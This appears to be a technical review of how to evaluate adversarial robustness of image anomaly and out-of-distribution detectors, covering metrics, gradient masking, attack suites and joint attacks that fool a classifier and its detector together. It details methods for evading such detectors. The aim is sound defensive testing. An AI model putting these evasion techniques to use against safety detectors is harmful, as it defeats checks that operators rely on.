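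FPR@95 is a fair summary of how far the two groups of scores overlap. It doesn't describe deployment, because setting its threshold requires the scores of the perturbed anomalies, which an operator wouldn't have. *TriScore* sets its deployment threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on held-out normal images. At that threshold, an attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector left 86% to 99% of inputs misclassified and undetected, depending on the network. The attacked inputs were altered photographs of familiar classes, so these are failures to detect tampering, and their rate may not predict how often the detector would miss an unfamiliar object.

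Recalibrating a fixed threshold on live data gives an attacker another way to make the detector miss anomalies. Suppose the operator of the eight-score detector sets the threshold at the highest normal score, which is 4. If a false-alarm attack is under way during recalibration, the threshold rises to 5.8. The detector then misses two of the four anomalies even if nobody perturbs them, and all four under a miss attack. The operator should recalibrate only on data that an attacker could not have altered.

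The term "false positive rate" can also mean two opposite things. Meinke and colleagues report it at a 95% true positive rate without saying which group counts as positive. Their figures for a set of 300 anomalous images always change in steps of a third of a percentage point, or one image in 300, so they must be counting anomalous images. Their measure is therefore a miss rate, the share of anomalies accepted as normal when the threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs. In *TriScore*, the term refers to false alarms, which are normal inputs flagged as anomalous.

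For ProoD, with CIFAR-100 images as the anomalies, this miss rate looks much worse than AUROC:

| | AUROC | Share of anomalies missed |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.898 | 48.0% |
| After an actual attack | 0.468 | 99.7% |
| Guaranteed | 0.461 | 99.9% |

The two measures do not contradict each other. If an attack moved every anomaly to the median of the normal scores, AUROC would be 0.5, but a threshold at the 95th percentile would miss all of them. A detector that flags 5% of inputs at random would miss 95%. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that no existing method, including their own, gives useful bounds on the miss rate.

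A coarse score can fail in a similar way without an attack. *TriScore* tests a score that records only whether the predicted class changes when the image is flipped or cropped. On one collection of anomalous nature photographs, the score had an AUROC of 0.689 but an FPR@95 of 100%. More than 5% of the anomalies had the lowest possible score, so a threshold low enough to catch 95% of them also flagged every normal image.

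A high AUROC can also mislead an operator who takes a classifier's confidence at face value. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a digit classifier with Outlier Exposure, a method that trains a classifier to give low confidence on example anomalies. It separated letters from digits with an AUROC of 0.927, yet its average confidence on letters was 87.9%. With an average that high, at least three-quarters of the letters must have had a confidence above 50%, so a rule that rejected only images below 50% would have accepted those letters even without an attack.

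### Rare anomalies and unequal costs

AUROC gives the normal and anomalous groups equal weight, however rare anomalies are in practice. The factory described earlier makes 10,000 good parts a day and gets about 500 false alarms. If it also makes 10 defective parts a day and the detector catches nine of them, fewer than 2% of the 509 alarms are real. An attack that hides eight of those nine lowers the total to 501 alarms, which the operator would be unlikely to notice.

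The training of ProoD shows how an assumption about frequency enters a detector. Its loss gives equal weight to normal and anomalous inputs, as if they were equally common, which Meinke and colleagues consider very unlikely in practice. They correct for this by adding a constant $\Delta$ to the logit for "normal". If the network's probabilities were exact, the constant would be

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{\text{new ratio of normal to anomalous inputs}}{\text{old ratio}}.$$

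If normal and anomalous inputs start out equal in number, $\Delta=3$ corresponds to about 20 normal inputs for each anomalous one. This value was used for CIFAR-10, but it was chosen by comparing results on validation images because no real frequencies were available.

AUROC cannot detect a uniform change of this kind in a score. Lowering all eight scores in the example by 3 leaves it at 15/16, but a detector with its threshold at 4.5 then misses all four anomalies. (ProoD's own AUROC does change with $\Delta$, because the method mixes the adjusted probability with a classifier's output.)

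The damage an attack does also depends on the cost of each type of error. Suppose the factory's detector had the error rates of the eight-score example at a threshold of 4.5. A miss attack would let through 5 more of the 10 defective parts, and a false-alarm attack would reject 5,000 of the 10,000 good ones. AUROC is 12/16 in both cases. If a missed defect costs 100 times as much as a rejected good part, the false-alarm attack does ten times as much damage as the miss attack. If a missed defect costs 10,000 times as much, the miss attack does ten times as much damage as the false-alarm attack. The two attacks do equal damage at a cost ratio of 1,000, which is also the ratio of good to defective parts.

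Testers can't know every operator's costs, but they can report both error rates before and after each attack, at a threshold fixed on clean normal data. Operators can then weight those rates by their own frequencies and costs.

### When the attacker can choose the starting anomaly

Worst-case AUROC uses the worst perturbation of each anomaly, then averages over the anomalies. A stricter version would also let the attacker choose which anomaly to perturb. In the eight-score example, the attacker would always choose the anomaly that scores 3.5 and lower its score to 1.7. That anomaly would then outscore only one of the four normal inputs, so the stricter AUROC is 1/4 instead of 12/16.

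Meinke and colleagues reject this version as uninteresting because a single anomaly that the detector confidently accepts brings the measure close to zero. Almost any detector will accept at least one anomaly in a large and varied collection, if only because some look exactly like normal inputs, so the measure would be near zero for both good and bad detectors.

That is a good reason not to rank detectors by it, but some real attackers can choose which anomaly to use. Suppose that, after perturbation, one anomaly in 1,000 scores below 99% of normal inputs and all the others score above every normal input. The averaged AUROC is about 0.999, but for an attacker who can always use that one anomaly, it is 0.01.

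At a fixed threshold, the attacker's chance of success grows with the number of anomalies they can try. If each perturbed anomaly has an independent 1% chance of escaping detection, the chance that at least one escapes is 63% with 100 anomalies and 95% with 300. An attacker with a copy of the detector can search privately for one that escapes. Without a copy, they have to try the anomalies on the real system, and would set off 99 alarms on average before the first success.

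How much choice the attacker has over which anomaly to hide depends on the setting. An intruder can often reach the same goal with several tools, and a supplier with a mixed batch of defective parts can decide which ones to ship. Someone who needs to hide a particular leaking capsule has no choice, so the relevant figure is the result for that kind of leak. The threat model should therefore state which anomalies the attacker can choose from.

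Testers can also report the miss rate for each kind of anomaly, because a supplier who knew which defects the detector misses most often would ship parts with those defects. An overall miss rate of 1% could mean that the detector misses 20% of cracked parts and no other anomalies, if cracked parts make up 5% of the anomalies tested.

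## Why do attacks miss weaknesses in detectors, and what should an attack suite contain?

When an attack barely changes a detector's scores, either no harmful perturbation exists within the budget or the attack failed to find one. The adversarial AUROC is high in both cases. Gradient masking occurs when a model makes gradient attacks fail even though harmful perturbations exist. It is a particular problem for anomaly detectors because training a detector to resist miss attacks tends to remove the gradient that the attack follows.

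### Flat regions around anomalies

Bitterwolf and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested GOOD, a classifier they had trained to keep its confidence low everywhere within the budget around example anomalies. The simplest way for a network to do this is to give the same output across the whole region. GOOD consists mainly of units called ReLUs, which output $\max(0,a)$, where $a$ is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. When $a$ is negative, the unit is off, and small changes to its inputs have no effect. If every unit in a layer is off, no information about the image gets past that layer, so the score is constant and its gradient is exactly zero.

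A network that classifies normal inputs well is unlikely to be flat around them, because it has to tell the classes apart. The problem should therefore affect miss attacks more than false-alarm attacks.

To see how PGD fails, suppose an image consists of one pixel $x$ between 0 and 1, and the detector has a single unit:

$$s(x)=1-\max(0,\;2x-1.4).$$

The detector flags any input that scores above 0.9. For an anomaly at $x=0.5$, the weighted sum is −0.4, so the unit outputs 0 and the score is 1. PGD computes a gradient of zero, and since the sign of zero is zero, the pixel stays at 0.5 however many steps the attack takes. But a budget of 0.3 lets the attacker set the pixel to 0.8. The unit then outputs 0.2 and the score drops to 0.8, below the threshold.

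Random starting points help in this small example. The slope begins at $x=0.7$, so a random start between 0.2 and 0.8 lands on it one time in six, and five starts have a 60% chance of finding it. In larger images they can be useless. Suppose the unit responds to the average of 784 pixels, the number in an MNIST digit, and every pixel is at 0.5. Raising every pixel by 0.3 turns the unit on. But independent random changes between −0.3 and 0.3 almost cancel out, so the average typically moves by only 0.006. It would have to move by 0.2 to reach the slope, which is 32 standard deviations, and no realistic number of restarts would achieve that.

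A large random start can even weaken an attack. Bitterwolf and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, and random noise of that size often moved an image into a flat region. They therefore started within 0.01 of the original image, but most of the anomalous images were already in flat regions.

Meinke and colleagues had the same difficulty when they searched far outside the normal range of pixel values for directions in which a detector remains confident. They could not run their gradient search on GOOD because all the units in its last hidden layer were off in every distant region they examined. GOOD's confidence stayed low in the directions they checked, but it is not guaranteed to stay low in all others.

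A detector with a zero gradient may still be robust. If the units stay off throughout the perturbation budget, no perturbation within it can change the score, and interval bounds can sometimes prove this. Without such a proof, a tester has to search for a nonzero gradient at other points within the budget.

### Gradients that are tiny or keep changing direction

Gradients can also fail where the score is not flat. When a score passes through a softmax or sigmoid function, rounding can reduce its gradient to zero. The attacker can avoid this by using the logits instead.

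Some detectors are designed to make perturbations die out, which can also shrink the gradient. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) describes AROS, a detector in which an image's features evolve according to a learned differential equation. Training encourages the features of normal inputs to settle at one set of stable points and those of anomalous inputs at another.

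A standard equation with this behaviour is $dz/dt=z-z^3$, which has stable points at 1 and −1. If 1 stands for anomalous and −1 for normal, a shift of 0.4 can hide an anomaly, because a feature that starts at 0.3 settles at 1 and one that starts at −0.1 settles at −1. But after 20 units of time, the slope of the final state with respect to a starting value of 0.3 is only about $10^{-16}$. PGD can still use the sign of this slope, but after 60 units the slope is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent, and the attack stops. This example only illustrates the risk, and AROS may not have the problem.

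The detector COBRA, which Mirzaei and colleagues trained on normal images and severely distorted copies of them, has a different weakness as a target. Its score depends on the similarity between an image's features and those of the most similar normal training image, so its gradient can change direction abruptly, like that of the nearest-neighbour detectors described earlier. An attacker can replace the score with a smooth version,

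$$\tilde s(x)=-\frac1\beta\ln\sum_i e^{\beta\,\mathrm{sim}(x,x_i)},$$

where $\mathrm{sim}(x,x_i)$ is the similarity to training image $x_i$. All the closest training images then contribute to the gradient. A larger $\beta$ makes the formula a better match for the real score but also makes the gradient more abrupt, so it is worth trying several values. The tester should still measure success with the real score.

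### Why AutoAttack needs more than a new objective

AutoAttack is the standard suite of attacks for image classifiers. It includes several versions of Auto-PGD, which chooses PGD's step sizes automatically. It also includes FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help.

One version of Auto-PGD maximises the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). If $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits, the ratio is

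$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{j\neq y}z_j}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

With logits (2, 1, 0) and class 1 correct, the DLR loss equals −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 1,000 makes the probability of class 1 round to exactly 1, which removes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. The DLR loss is still −0.5, and the signs of its gradient are still usable. Using DLR therefore keeps a test from failing just because a classifier's logits are very large.

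The formula needs at least three logits, and many anomaly detectors have only one or two outputs. Replacing the third-largest logit with the second-largest doesn't help, because the numerator and denominator would then have the same size. The ratio would always be 1 or −1, so the attack would have no gradient to follow.

When Mirzaei and colleagues tested COBRA, they replaced the DLR part with ordinary PGD and aimed the other parts at the anomaly score. Mirzaei and Mathis also made the anomaly score the objective of all their attacks on AROS, which has two outputs, one for normal and one for anomalous.

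Little protection is lost when the score is a plain distance or similarity, because the scale of such a score doesn't affect sign-based PGD. Losing that protection matters more for AROS, whose score is a probability and can saturate. An attacker can avoid the saturation by using the difference between the two outputs before the softmax. For COBRA, the replacement also makes the suite less varied, because the researchers already run PGD as a separate test.

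AutoAttack's targeted attacks push an image towards one wrong class at a time. A single anomaly score has no classes to target, but there may still be several ways to lower it. If the score is based on the maximum softmax probability, for example, an attack can make an anomaly look normal by raising the probability of any one of the classifier's classes. The tester can run one attack per class and keep the lowest anomaly score.

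The suite was also built to count changed labels. FAB looks for a point just across the decision boundary, and in the standard procedure, once one attack changes an image's label, later attacks skip that image. Skipping it saves time and doesn't affect a classifier's measured accuracy. But a worst-case AUROC depends on the lowest score each anomaly can reach, so stopping just below a threshold makes the detector look more robust than it is.

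If the adapted suite kept these features, they may help explain why it was weaker than 1,000-step PGD against COBRA on five of six image collections. The AUROC results were:

| Images | No attack | PGD | Adapted AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.837 | 0.623 | 0.659 | 0.607 | 0.645 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.769 | 0.517 | 0.548 | 0.501 | 0.530 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.931 | 0.896 | 0.874 | 0.908 | 0.916 |
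| ImageNet, 30 classes | 0.852 | 0.570 | 0.594 | 0.618 | 0.536 |
| MVTec AD | 0.891 | 0.751 | 0.770 | 0.748 | 0.763 |
| VisA | 0.752 | 0.738 | 0.749 | 0.716 | 0.735 |

Adaptive AutoAttack is a variant of AutoAttack that adjusts its starting points as it runs, and CAA combines several attack methods. No attack was the strongest on every dataset, and PGD was not the strongest on any. The paper's class-by-class results list 0.874 on Fashion-MNIST for Adaptive AutoAttack instead, so two entries in that row may be mixed up.

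Against AROS, AutoAttack did better than PGD on eight of nine pairs of normal and anomalous collections, but by at most 0.030. A result labelled "AutoAttack" therefore doesn't necessarily come from the stronger test.

### Two suites built for detectors

Bitterwolf et al. and Meinke et al. designed their suites to account for flat regions. Both suites consist of miss attacks, which raise the classifier's confidence in anomalous images. Both keep pixel values between 0 and 1, so every perturbed input is a valid image.

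The attack suite for GOOD starts with Auto-PGD, run for 500 steps with five restarts. Auto-PGD sets its step size automatically, which guards against steps that are too large to converge or too small to make progress.

On MNIST, the researchers added an attack that starts by increasing the image's contrast as far as the budget allows. With a budget of 0.3, it sets every pixel above 0.7 to 1 and darkens the others by 0.3, stopping at 0. Pixels at 0.8 and 0.6, for example, become 1 and 0.3, so the difference between them grows from 0.2 to 0.7. In the researchers' experience, such images were more likely to have a usable gradient.

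From there, the attack takes 200 steps of PGD with momentum and backtracking. Momentum keeps most of the previous step's direction, so a single erratic gradient has less influence. With backtracking, the attack returns to the previous image and halves the step size whenever a step doesn't raise the confidence. This guards against steps into flat regions, where ordinary PGD would get stuck. The step size starts at 0.1 and increases by 10% after each successful step.

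The last part is a transfer attack. For each detector, the researchers started the 200-step attack from the best images that their attacks had found against all the other detectors. This can find weaknesses that a detector shares with others, even when its own gradients are useless near the original image.

Without the transfer attack, CEDA appeared much more robust. Outlier Exposure behaved very differently, which surprised the researchers because the two methods have nearly the same training objective. A tester therefore can't predict from the training method whether gradient attacks will work. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that, even with all these attacks, they may have overestimated the robustness of some detectors.

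The later suite, for ProoD, is more varied in its starting points and adds Square Attack. The two compare as follows:

| Part of the suite | Bitterwolf and colleagues | Meinke and colleagues | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | 500 steps, 5 restarts | 500 steps, 5 restarts, except on ImageNet images | Badly chosen step size |
| PGD with momentum and backtracking | 200 steps | 200 steps | Stepping into a flat region |
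| Starting points for the 200-step attack | Raised contrast (MNIST), best images from other detectors | Lowered contrast, 3 with uniform noise, 3 with very slight noise | No gradient at the original image |
| Square Attack | Not included | 5,000 queries | Missing or misleading gradients |

The uniform noise can be as large as the budget allows, while the slight noise has a standard deviation of only 0.0001. The low-contrast start moves every pixel as far towards mid-grey as the budget allows. At ProoD's budget of 0.01, a pixel at 0.80 moves to 0.79. The earlier suite raised the contrast and this one lowers it, so neither direction is a safe choice for every detector.

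Square Attack needs only the score, so it still works when a non-differentiable step has removed the gradient. It is less useful where the score is flat, because changing a patch without changing the score gives the attacker no information. In the 784-pixel example, an attacker who started from the original image and brightened one patch by 0.3 would see no change in the score until the patch covered two-thirds of the image.

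The ProoD suite takes fewer gradient steps per image than the PGD tests of COBRA and AROS, but it searches in more varied ways. It takes up to 3,900 gradient steps (2,500 for Auto-PGD and 1,400 for the seven other starts), plus 5,000 queries. The PGD tests of COBRA and AROS use 1,000 steps from each of 10 random starts, or 10,000 in total.

The ProoD suite can be effective. It broke two published defences, and on all the image collections in ProoD's main comparison, the adversarial AUROC was within 0.014 of the guaranteed AUROC, so no attack could have done much better there. The same suite may be much weaker against other detectors. For a retrained version of GOOD, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as the anomalies, the guaranteed AUROC was 0.434 and the adversarial AUROC was 0.768. Meinke and colleagues think GOOD is harder to attack because the attacker must raise confidence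 in an essentially random class. If so, attacking each class in turn might narrow the gap, though part of the gap could also come from a loose proof.

### How strong is a transfer attack?

A transfer attack is a useful check only if it can defeat a weak detector. Mirzaei and Mathis ran three transfer attacks, with a budget of 16/255, against AROS and two other detectors. One of the other two, DHM, has no defence against attacks. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the anomalies, PGD with a budget of 8/255 lowered DHM's AUROC from 1.000 to 0.018. The transfer attacks had twice that budget but left DHM with an AUROC between 0.601 and 0.729.

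On the same images, AROS kept an AUROC of at least 0.823 under the transfer attacks and 0.703 under PGD at 16/255. If the transfer attacks had done better than PGD, that would have been a clear sign of gradient masking. They did worse, but this is only weak evidence against masking, because they were also far weaker than PGD against a detector with no defence.

A stronger version would use the perturbed images as starting points for further PGD on the detector under test, as Bitterwolf and colleagues did. The transferred image then only has to be somewhere the detector has a usable gradient.

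### Random and non-differentiable steps

Some detectors add random noise to an image or crop it at random before scoring it. The score and its gradient then change each time the detector runs, so PGD follows a slightly different objective at every step. Attackers usually handle this by averaging the gradient over many runs before taking a step, a method called expectation over transformation.

Suppose the average slope for one pixel is 0.1, but the randomness adds an error with a standard deviation of 1. A single run then gives the correct sign only 54% of the time. Averaging over 100 runs reduces the error to 0.1 and gives the correct sign 84% of the time, and averaging over 400 runs raises this to 98%. An attack with 100 steps and 400 runs per step needs 40,000 gradients for each image. A test that uses far fewer can easily make a randomised detector look robust.

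Randomness can also make an attack look stronger than it is. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest of 1,000 scores for the same image will be about 0.32 below the average, even if the perturbation does nothing. The tester should choose the best perturbed image and then score it again with fresh randomness.

Other detectors contain a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. Suppose a detector rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before computing the score. A value of 125 becomes 128, and small changes to it have no effect, so the gradient is zero. The attacker can apply the real rounding when computing the score, but treat it as leaving its input unchanged when computing the gradient. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation. If the resulting gradient points downwards, three steps of 2 levels move the value from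 125 to 119, which rounds to 112. The attacker has changed the original value by only 6 levels, but the rounded value has changed by 16.

The approximation works well here because rounding changes each value only slightly. If a step transforms the image more heavily, the attacker may have to train a smooth network to imitate it, like the surrogate for nearest-neighbour distances described earlier.

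The few-shot study that introduced that surrogate also tested a defended detector with an adaptive attack, one designed for that defence. The adaptive attack lowered AUROC further than plain PGD did on most of the study's datasets, and it reduced AUROC to 0.671 on MVTec AD. Testing with plain PGD alone would therefore have overstated the defence's robustness.

### Signs that an attack has failed

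If AUROC rises under attack, the attack has failed, since the attacker could have left every input unchanged. Some published results show such a rise. When Mirzaei and colleagues trained COBRA with the digit 1 as the normal class and the other digits as anomalies, its AUROC was 0.399 without an attack and 0.993 under PGD. On carpets from MVTec AD, it rose from 0.607 to 0.849.

An attack with the wrong sign could cause such an increase. So could an attack that keeps its last image instead of its most harmful one, or a comparison of figures from different models. Whatever the cause, the higher figures do not measure robustness. COBRA's average over the ten MNIST digits was 0.964 under attack, but it would be at most about 0.90 if unperturbed images counted as possible attacks.

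Testing at larger budgets is another way to check an attack. Every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the worst-case AUROC cannot rise as the budget grows. On MVTec AD, COBRA's AUROC under PGD fell from 0.751 at 2/255 to 0.561 at 4/255 and 0.342 at 8/255. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell only from 0.896 at 4/255 to 0.891 at 8/255. Another attack had lowered it to 0.874 at 4/255, so the worst case at 8/255 is at most 0.874, and PGD missed it.

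A large number of steps can also make an attack look stronger than it is. In the tests of AROS, Mirzaei and Mathis set the step size to 2.5 times the budget divided by the number of steps. With a budget of 8/255 and 1,000 steps, each step changes a pixel by 0.02 levels, and all the steps together can cover 20 levels, the same distance as ten steps of 2 levels. The smaller steps follow the gradient more precisely but are no better at crossing a flat region. In the ProoD suite, by contrast, the first step of the 200-step attack is ten times as large as the whole budget, so it can take a pixel to the edge of the allowed range at once.

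Averages hide most attack failures, so a tester should also keep a record for each input. If the gradient was exactly zero at the start, the attack needs a different starting point or objective. If the score was still falling at the last step, the attack needs more steps. If restarts end at very different scores, more restarts would probably find a lower one. If Square Attack finds a lower score than PGD, the gradients are probably misleading.

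### A protocol for testing a detector

1. **State the score and the threshold.** Give the formula for the number that the deployed detector compares with its threshold, and list every step that produces it, including resizing and rounding. Set the threshold on unperturbed normal data before running any attack.

2. **Attack the final score.** Compute the gradient through all of those steps. If the score saturates or jumps between neighbours, use a smoother substitute to guide the attack, but record the real score.

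3. **Attack anomalous inputs, normal inputs and both.** The third test needs no extra attacks, because the tester can combine the perturbed inputs from the first two. Report AUROC for all three, and the miss and false-alarm rates at the fixed threshold.

4. **Vary the starting points.** Use the original input, slight noise, noise as large as the budget, and images with raised and lowered contrast. For a miss attack, also start by moving the anomaly as far towards a normal input as the budget allows. The detector is less likely to be flat near normal inputs, so this is a promising place to look for a slope.

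5. **Add gradient-free and transfer attacks.** Run them on an undefended detector first. If they can't defeat it, they are too weak to serve as a check on a defended one.

6. **Keep the worst result for each input.** Compare all attacks and restarts, and include the unperturbed input among the candidates, so that an attack can never improve the result.

7. **Raise the budget until detection fails.** At a budget that covers the full range of pixel values, an attacker can turn any anomaly into a normal image. If AUROC under a miss attack is still well above zero at that point, the attack is broken. Plot AUROC against the budget, and investigate any stretch where the curve levels off or rises.

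8. **Publish the perturbed inputs.** Other researchers can then recompute the scores, use the images as starting points for their own attacks, and check that the anomalies are still anomalies. Saving a perturbed image in an ordinary 8-bit file rounds each value by up to half a level, which can undo part of a finely tuned attack. If real attackers can submit only such files, the tester should round the images before scoring them. Otherwise, the published files should keep the exact values.

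## What changes when a detector protects a classifier?

Many anomaly detectors protect an image classifier. The detector scores each image, and the system uses the classifier's answer only if the score is below a threshold. An attacker who starts from a normal image, such as a photograph of a stop sign, must alter it so that the classifier assigns the wrong class and the anomaly score stays below the threshold. Papers report results from three different attacks on such systems and often call any of these results "adversarial robustness".

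### Three attacks under one name

| Attack | Starting image | What the attacker optimises | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-only | Normal | The classifier's loss | Wrong class, and the detector happens to accept the image |
| Detector-only | Normal or anomalous | The anomaly score | The detector rejects a normal image or accepts an anomalous one |
| Joint | Normal | Both | Wrong class, and the detector accepts the image |

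An attack that targets only the classifier measures protection against someone who doesn't know about the detector. If the defense does poorly, it will also do poorly against an attacker who knows about the detector, because that attacker can submit the same images. A good result doesn't show that the defense would stop such an attacker, because the attack never tried to lower the anomaly score.

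*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates detector-only attacks with a car's vision system. In one example, a small change to a mailbox makes the detector accept it, and the classifier then has to assign it a class it knows, such as stop sign. All of those classes are wrong for a mailbox, so the attacker doesn't need to attack the classifier. In the second, a small change to a real stop sign makes the detector reject it, and the car doesn't stop. That example shows how easily someone can cause a false alarm, but not whether a misread stop sign would get past the detector.

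A joint attack tests exactly that. It looks for

$$\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\epsilon}\; L(x',y)-\lambda\,s(x'),$$

where $L$ is the classifier's loss, $s$ is the anomaly score and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the score gets. In the three-class example given earlier, logits of (0, 4, 0) would satisfy both goals for an image of class 1, since the classifier is confident in class 2.

Karunanayake and colleagues use "unified robustness" for resisting or detecting classifier-only attacks while also detecting unaltered OOD inputs, and "robust OOD detection" for resisting detector-only attacks. Neither term covers the joint attack. A detector that fully met their definition of robust OOD detection would accept every small perturbation of a normal image, including those that fool the classifier, so it would give the classifier no protection against them.

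Chen and colleagues consider this behaviour correct, because a slightly altered stop sign is still a stop sign. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) treat the same kind of image as an anomaly that the detector should flag, so a low score counts as a miss.

When a detector guards a classifier, the main concern is whether the system acts on a wrong answer. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) counts either the correct class or a rejection as a success on a perturbed image. On an unaltered image, only the correct class counts, so a system can't succeed by rejecting everything.

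### Classifier-only attacks on 16 detectors

Lorenz and colleagues tested 16 post-hoc detectors, which attach to a finished classifier without retraining it. They attacked only the classifier, using four methods. PGD and a one-step attack had a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR images and 4/255 on ImageNet. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the class. Masked PGD changes a random square of the image without limit, so the changes are visible.

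AUROC here compares attacked images with unaltered ones. With an ImageNet classifier called ResNet-50, the results for five of the detectors were:

| Score | PGD | One-step attack | DeepFool | Masked PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.9995 | 0.529 | 0.492 | 0.900 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.952 | 0.733 | 0.651 | 0.510 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.557 | 0.684 | 0.581 | 0.484 |
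| Maximum softmax probability | 0.041 | 0.705 | 0.608 | 0.222 |
| Energy | 0.001 | 0.744 | 0.638 | 0.106 |

Under PGD, 12 of the 16 detectors had an AUROC below 0.06, so they nearly always scored attacked images as more normal than untouched ones. This was a side effect of the attack, which made the classifier overconfident in the wrong class, as in the earlier examples. Most of these detectors use confidence as a sign of a normal image.

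The Mahalanobis detector better illustrates how a good result can mislead. It separated PGD images from unaltered ones almost perfectly, but did no better than chance against DeepFool, which changed the predicted class of every image. An attacker who knew about the detector would therefore choose DeepFool. Lorenz and colleagues attribute the resilience of Mahalanobis scores to their use of feature covariance. The DeepFool result suggests a narrower explanation, which is that PGD pushes the features far from every class average and a gentler attack does not.

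In the published results, the columns for two of the five combinations of network and image collection are identical to the last digit, probably because of a copying error. The results above come from a different column.

Lorenz and colleagues also propose a definition. They keep Chen and colleagues' condition that the perturbation must not change what the image shows or whether it is normal. They add that the classifier's attention map, a heat map of the regions that contributed to its decision, must differ between the original and the altered image:

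$$A_C(x)\neq A_C(x').$$

This condition is of little use for judging a detector, because any difference satisfies it, however slight or harmless, and it involves neither the anomaly score nor the threshold. DeepFool got past most of the detectors fairly often and left the maps nearly unchanged for many images.

Their four-level roadmap for testing is more practical. It starts with strong attacks on the classifier, moves on to larger networks and image collections, then to countermeasures, and ends with adaptive attacks. They ask researchers to complete at least the first level for every new OOD detector, and don't consider defence against adaptive attacks the ultimate goal. This standard may be reasonable for a detector meant only to detect unfamiliar objects, but first-level results can't show that a detector protects a classifier from an informed attacker.

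### Adding the detector to the attack

*TriScore* reports both kinds of test for one detector, which combines an energy score, an estimate of how close the image is to a decision boundary, and a measure of how much the class probabilities change when the image is flipped or cropped. The rationale is that an attack that keeps one of these signals normal will often disturb another.

The main evaluation used ten attacks, including PGD, DeepFool, AutoAttack and Square Attack, on four ImageNet classifiers. The attacks differ in how they search, but all ten targeted only the classifier. TriScore had the highest average AUROC of 16 detectors on every network, but the values were modest, from 0.62 to 0.72.

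The joint attack mentioned earlier, from a separate study in the same paper, used 40 steps of PGD at 4/255 on 2,000 images per network. The attack scaled the two gradients to equal length before combining them, so that $\lambda$ directly set their relative weight. The figures below are the shares of images that ended up both misclassified and undetected, at a threshold that flags 5% of normal images:

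| Network | $\lambda=0$ (classifier-only) | $\lambda=0.25$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=2$ | $\lambda=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% |

Of the four systems, the detector on Swin-T looked safest against the classifier-only attack but was the most vulnerable to the joint attack, so the classifier-only results did not rank the systems correctly.

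The joint attack worked so well because it could easily force a wrong class while also lowering the anomaly score. At the best weight for each network, the classifier misclassified at least 99.7% of the images it had originally got right. An undefended classifier gets many altered versions of an image wrong within the attack's budget, and the attacker needs only one that also has a low anomaly score. In the classifier-only test, the detector scored whichever misclassified version the attack reached first.

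The results for weights of 2 and 4 show how a joint attack can fail. Suppose raising a pixel increases the loss at a rate of 0.03 and the anomaly score at a rate of 0.02. With $\lambda=0.25$, the combined slope is 0.03 − 0.005, so PGD raises the pixel. With $\lambda=2$, it is 0.03 − 0.04, so PGD lowers it. If the score term outweighs the loss at too many pixels, the image keeps its correct class. A tester who had tried only $\lambda=2$ would have reported that the attack rarely succeeds. On ResNet-50, the attack with that setting did worse than one that ignored the detector.

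Results for attacks on the classifier alone can also vary with the details of the attack. On Swin-T, the run with $\lambda=0$ left only 16% of images misclassified and undetected. If the attack fooled the classifier on nearly all images, the detector would have flagged about 84% of them, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.79. In the ten-attack evaluation, the AUROC for PGD on the same network at the same budget was 0.63. The two versions of PGD probably used different settings.

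*TriScore* claims robustness only against attacks that ignore the detector. Its joint attack used a single starting point and an approximate gradient for one of the three signals, so a stronger attack might succeed even more often.

### A verifier trained on joint attacks

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, use joint attacks during training as well as testing. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a copy of it, the verifier, on images altered so that both networks misclassify them. The verifier learns to give these images their original labels. If the classifier predicts class $c$, the anomaly score is 1 minus the verifier's probability for $c$. An attacker therefore has to make both networks predict the same wrong class.

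They compared this detector with several standard scores, each of which faced an attack on its own score. Their figures can be set beside those of Lorenz and colleagues, because both groups ran PGD at 8/255 on a ResNet-18 classifier for CIFAR-10:

| Score | AUROC, classifier-only attack (Lorenz and colleagues) | AUROC, attack that includes the score (Vashagh and Razavi-Far) |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.845 | 0.006 |
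| Maximum softmax probability | 0.436 | 0.027 |
| Energy | 0.396 | 0.019 |
| Verifier | Not tested | 0.791 |

The comparison is rough because Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained their own networks, assigned each image a particular wrong class as the target, and used a simpler Mahalanobis score that ignores correlations between features. But these differences seem unlikely to explain a fall from 0.845 to nearly zero.

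The verifier did much better, but it still accepted 57% of the successful attacks on CIFAR-10 at a threshold that flagged about 5% of unaltered images. It accepted 57% on house numbers and 51% on STL-10, a collection of larger photographs. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, removing the training on joint attacks raised the share accepted from 54% to 99.8%, so this training provided almost all of the benefit.

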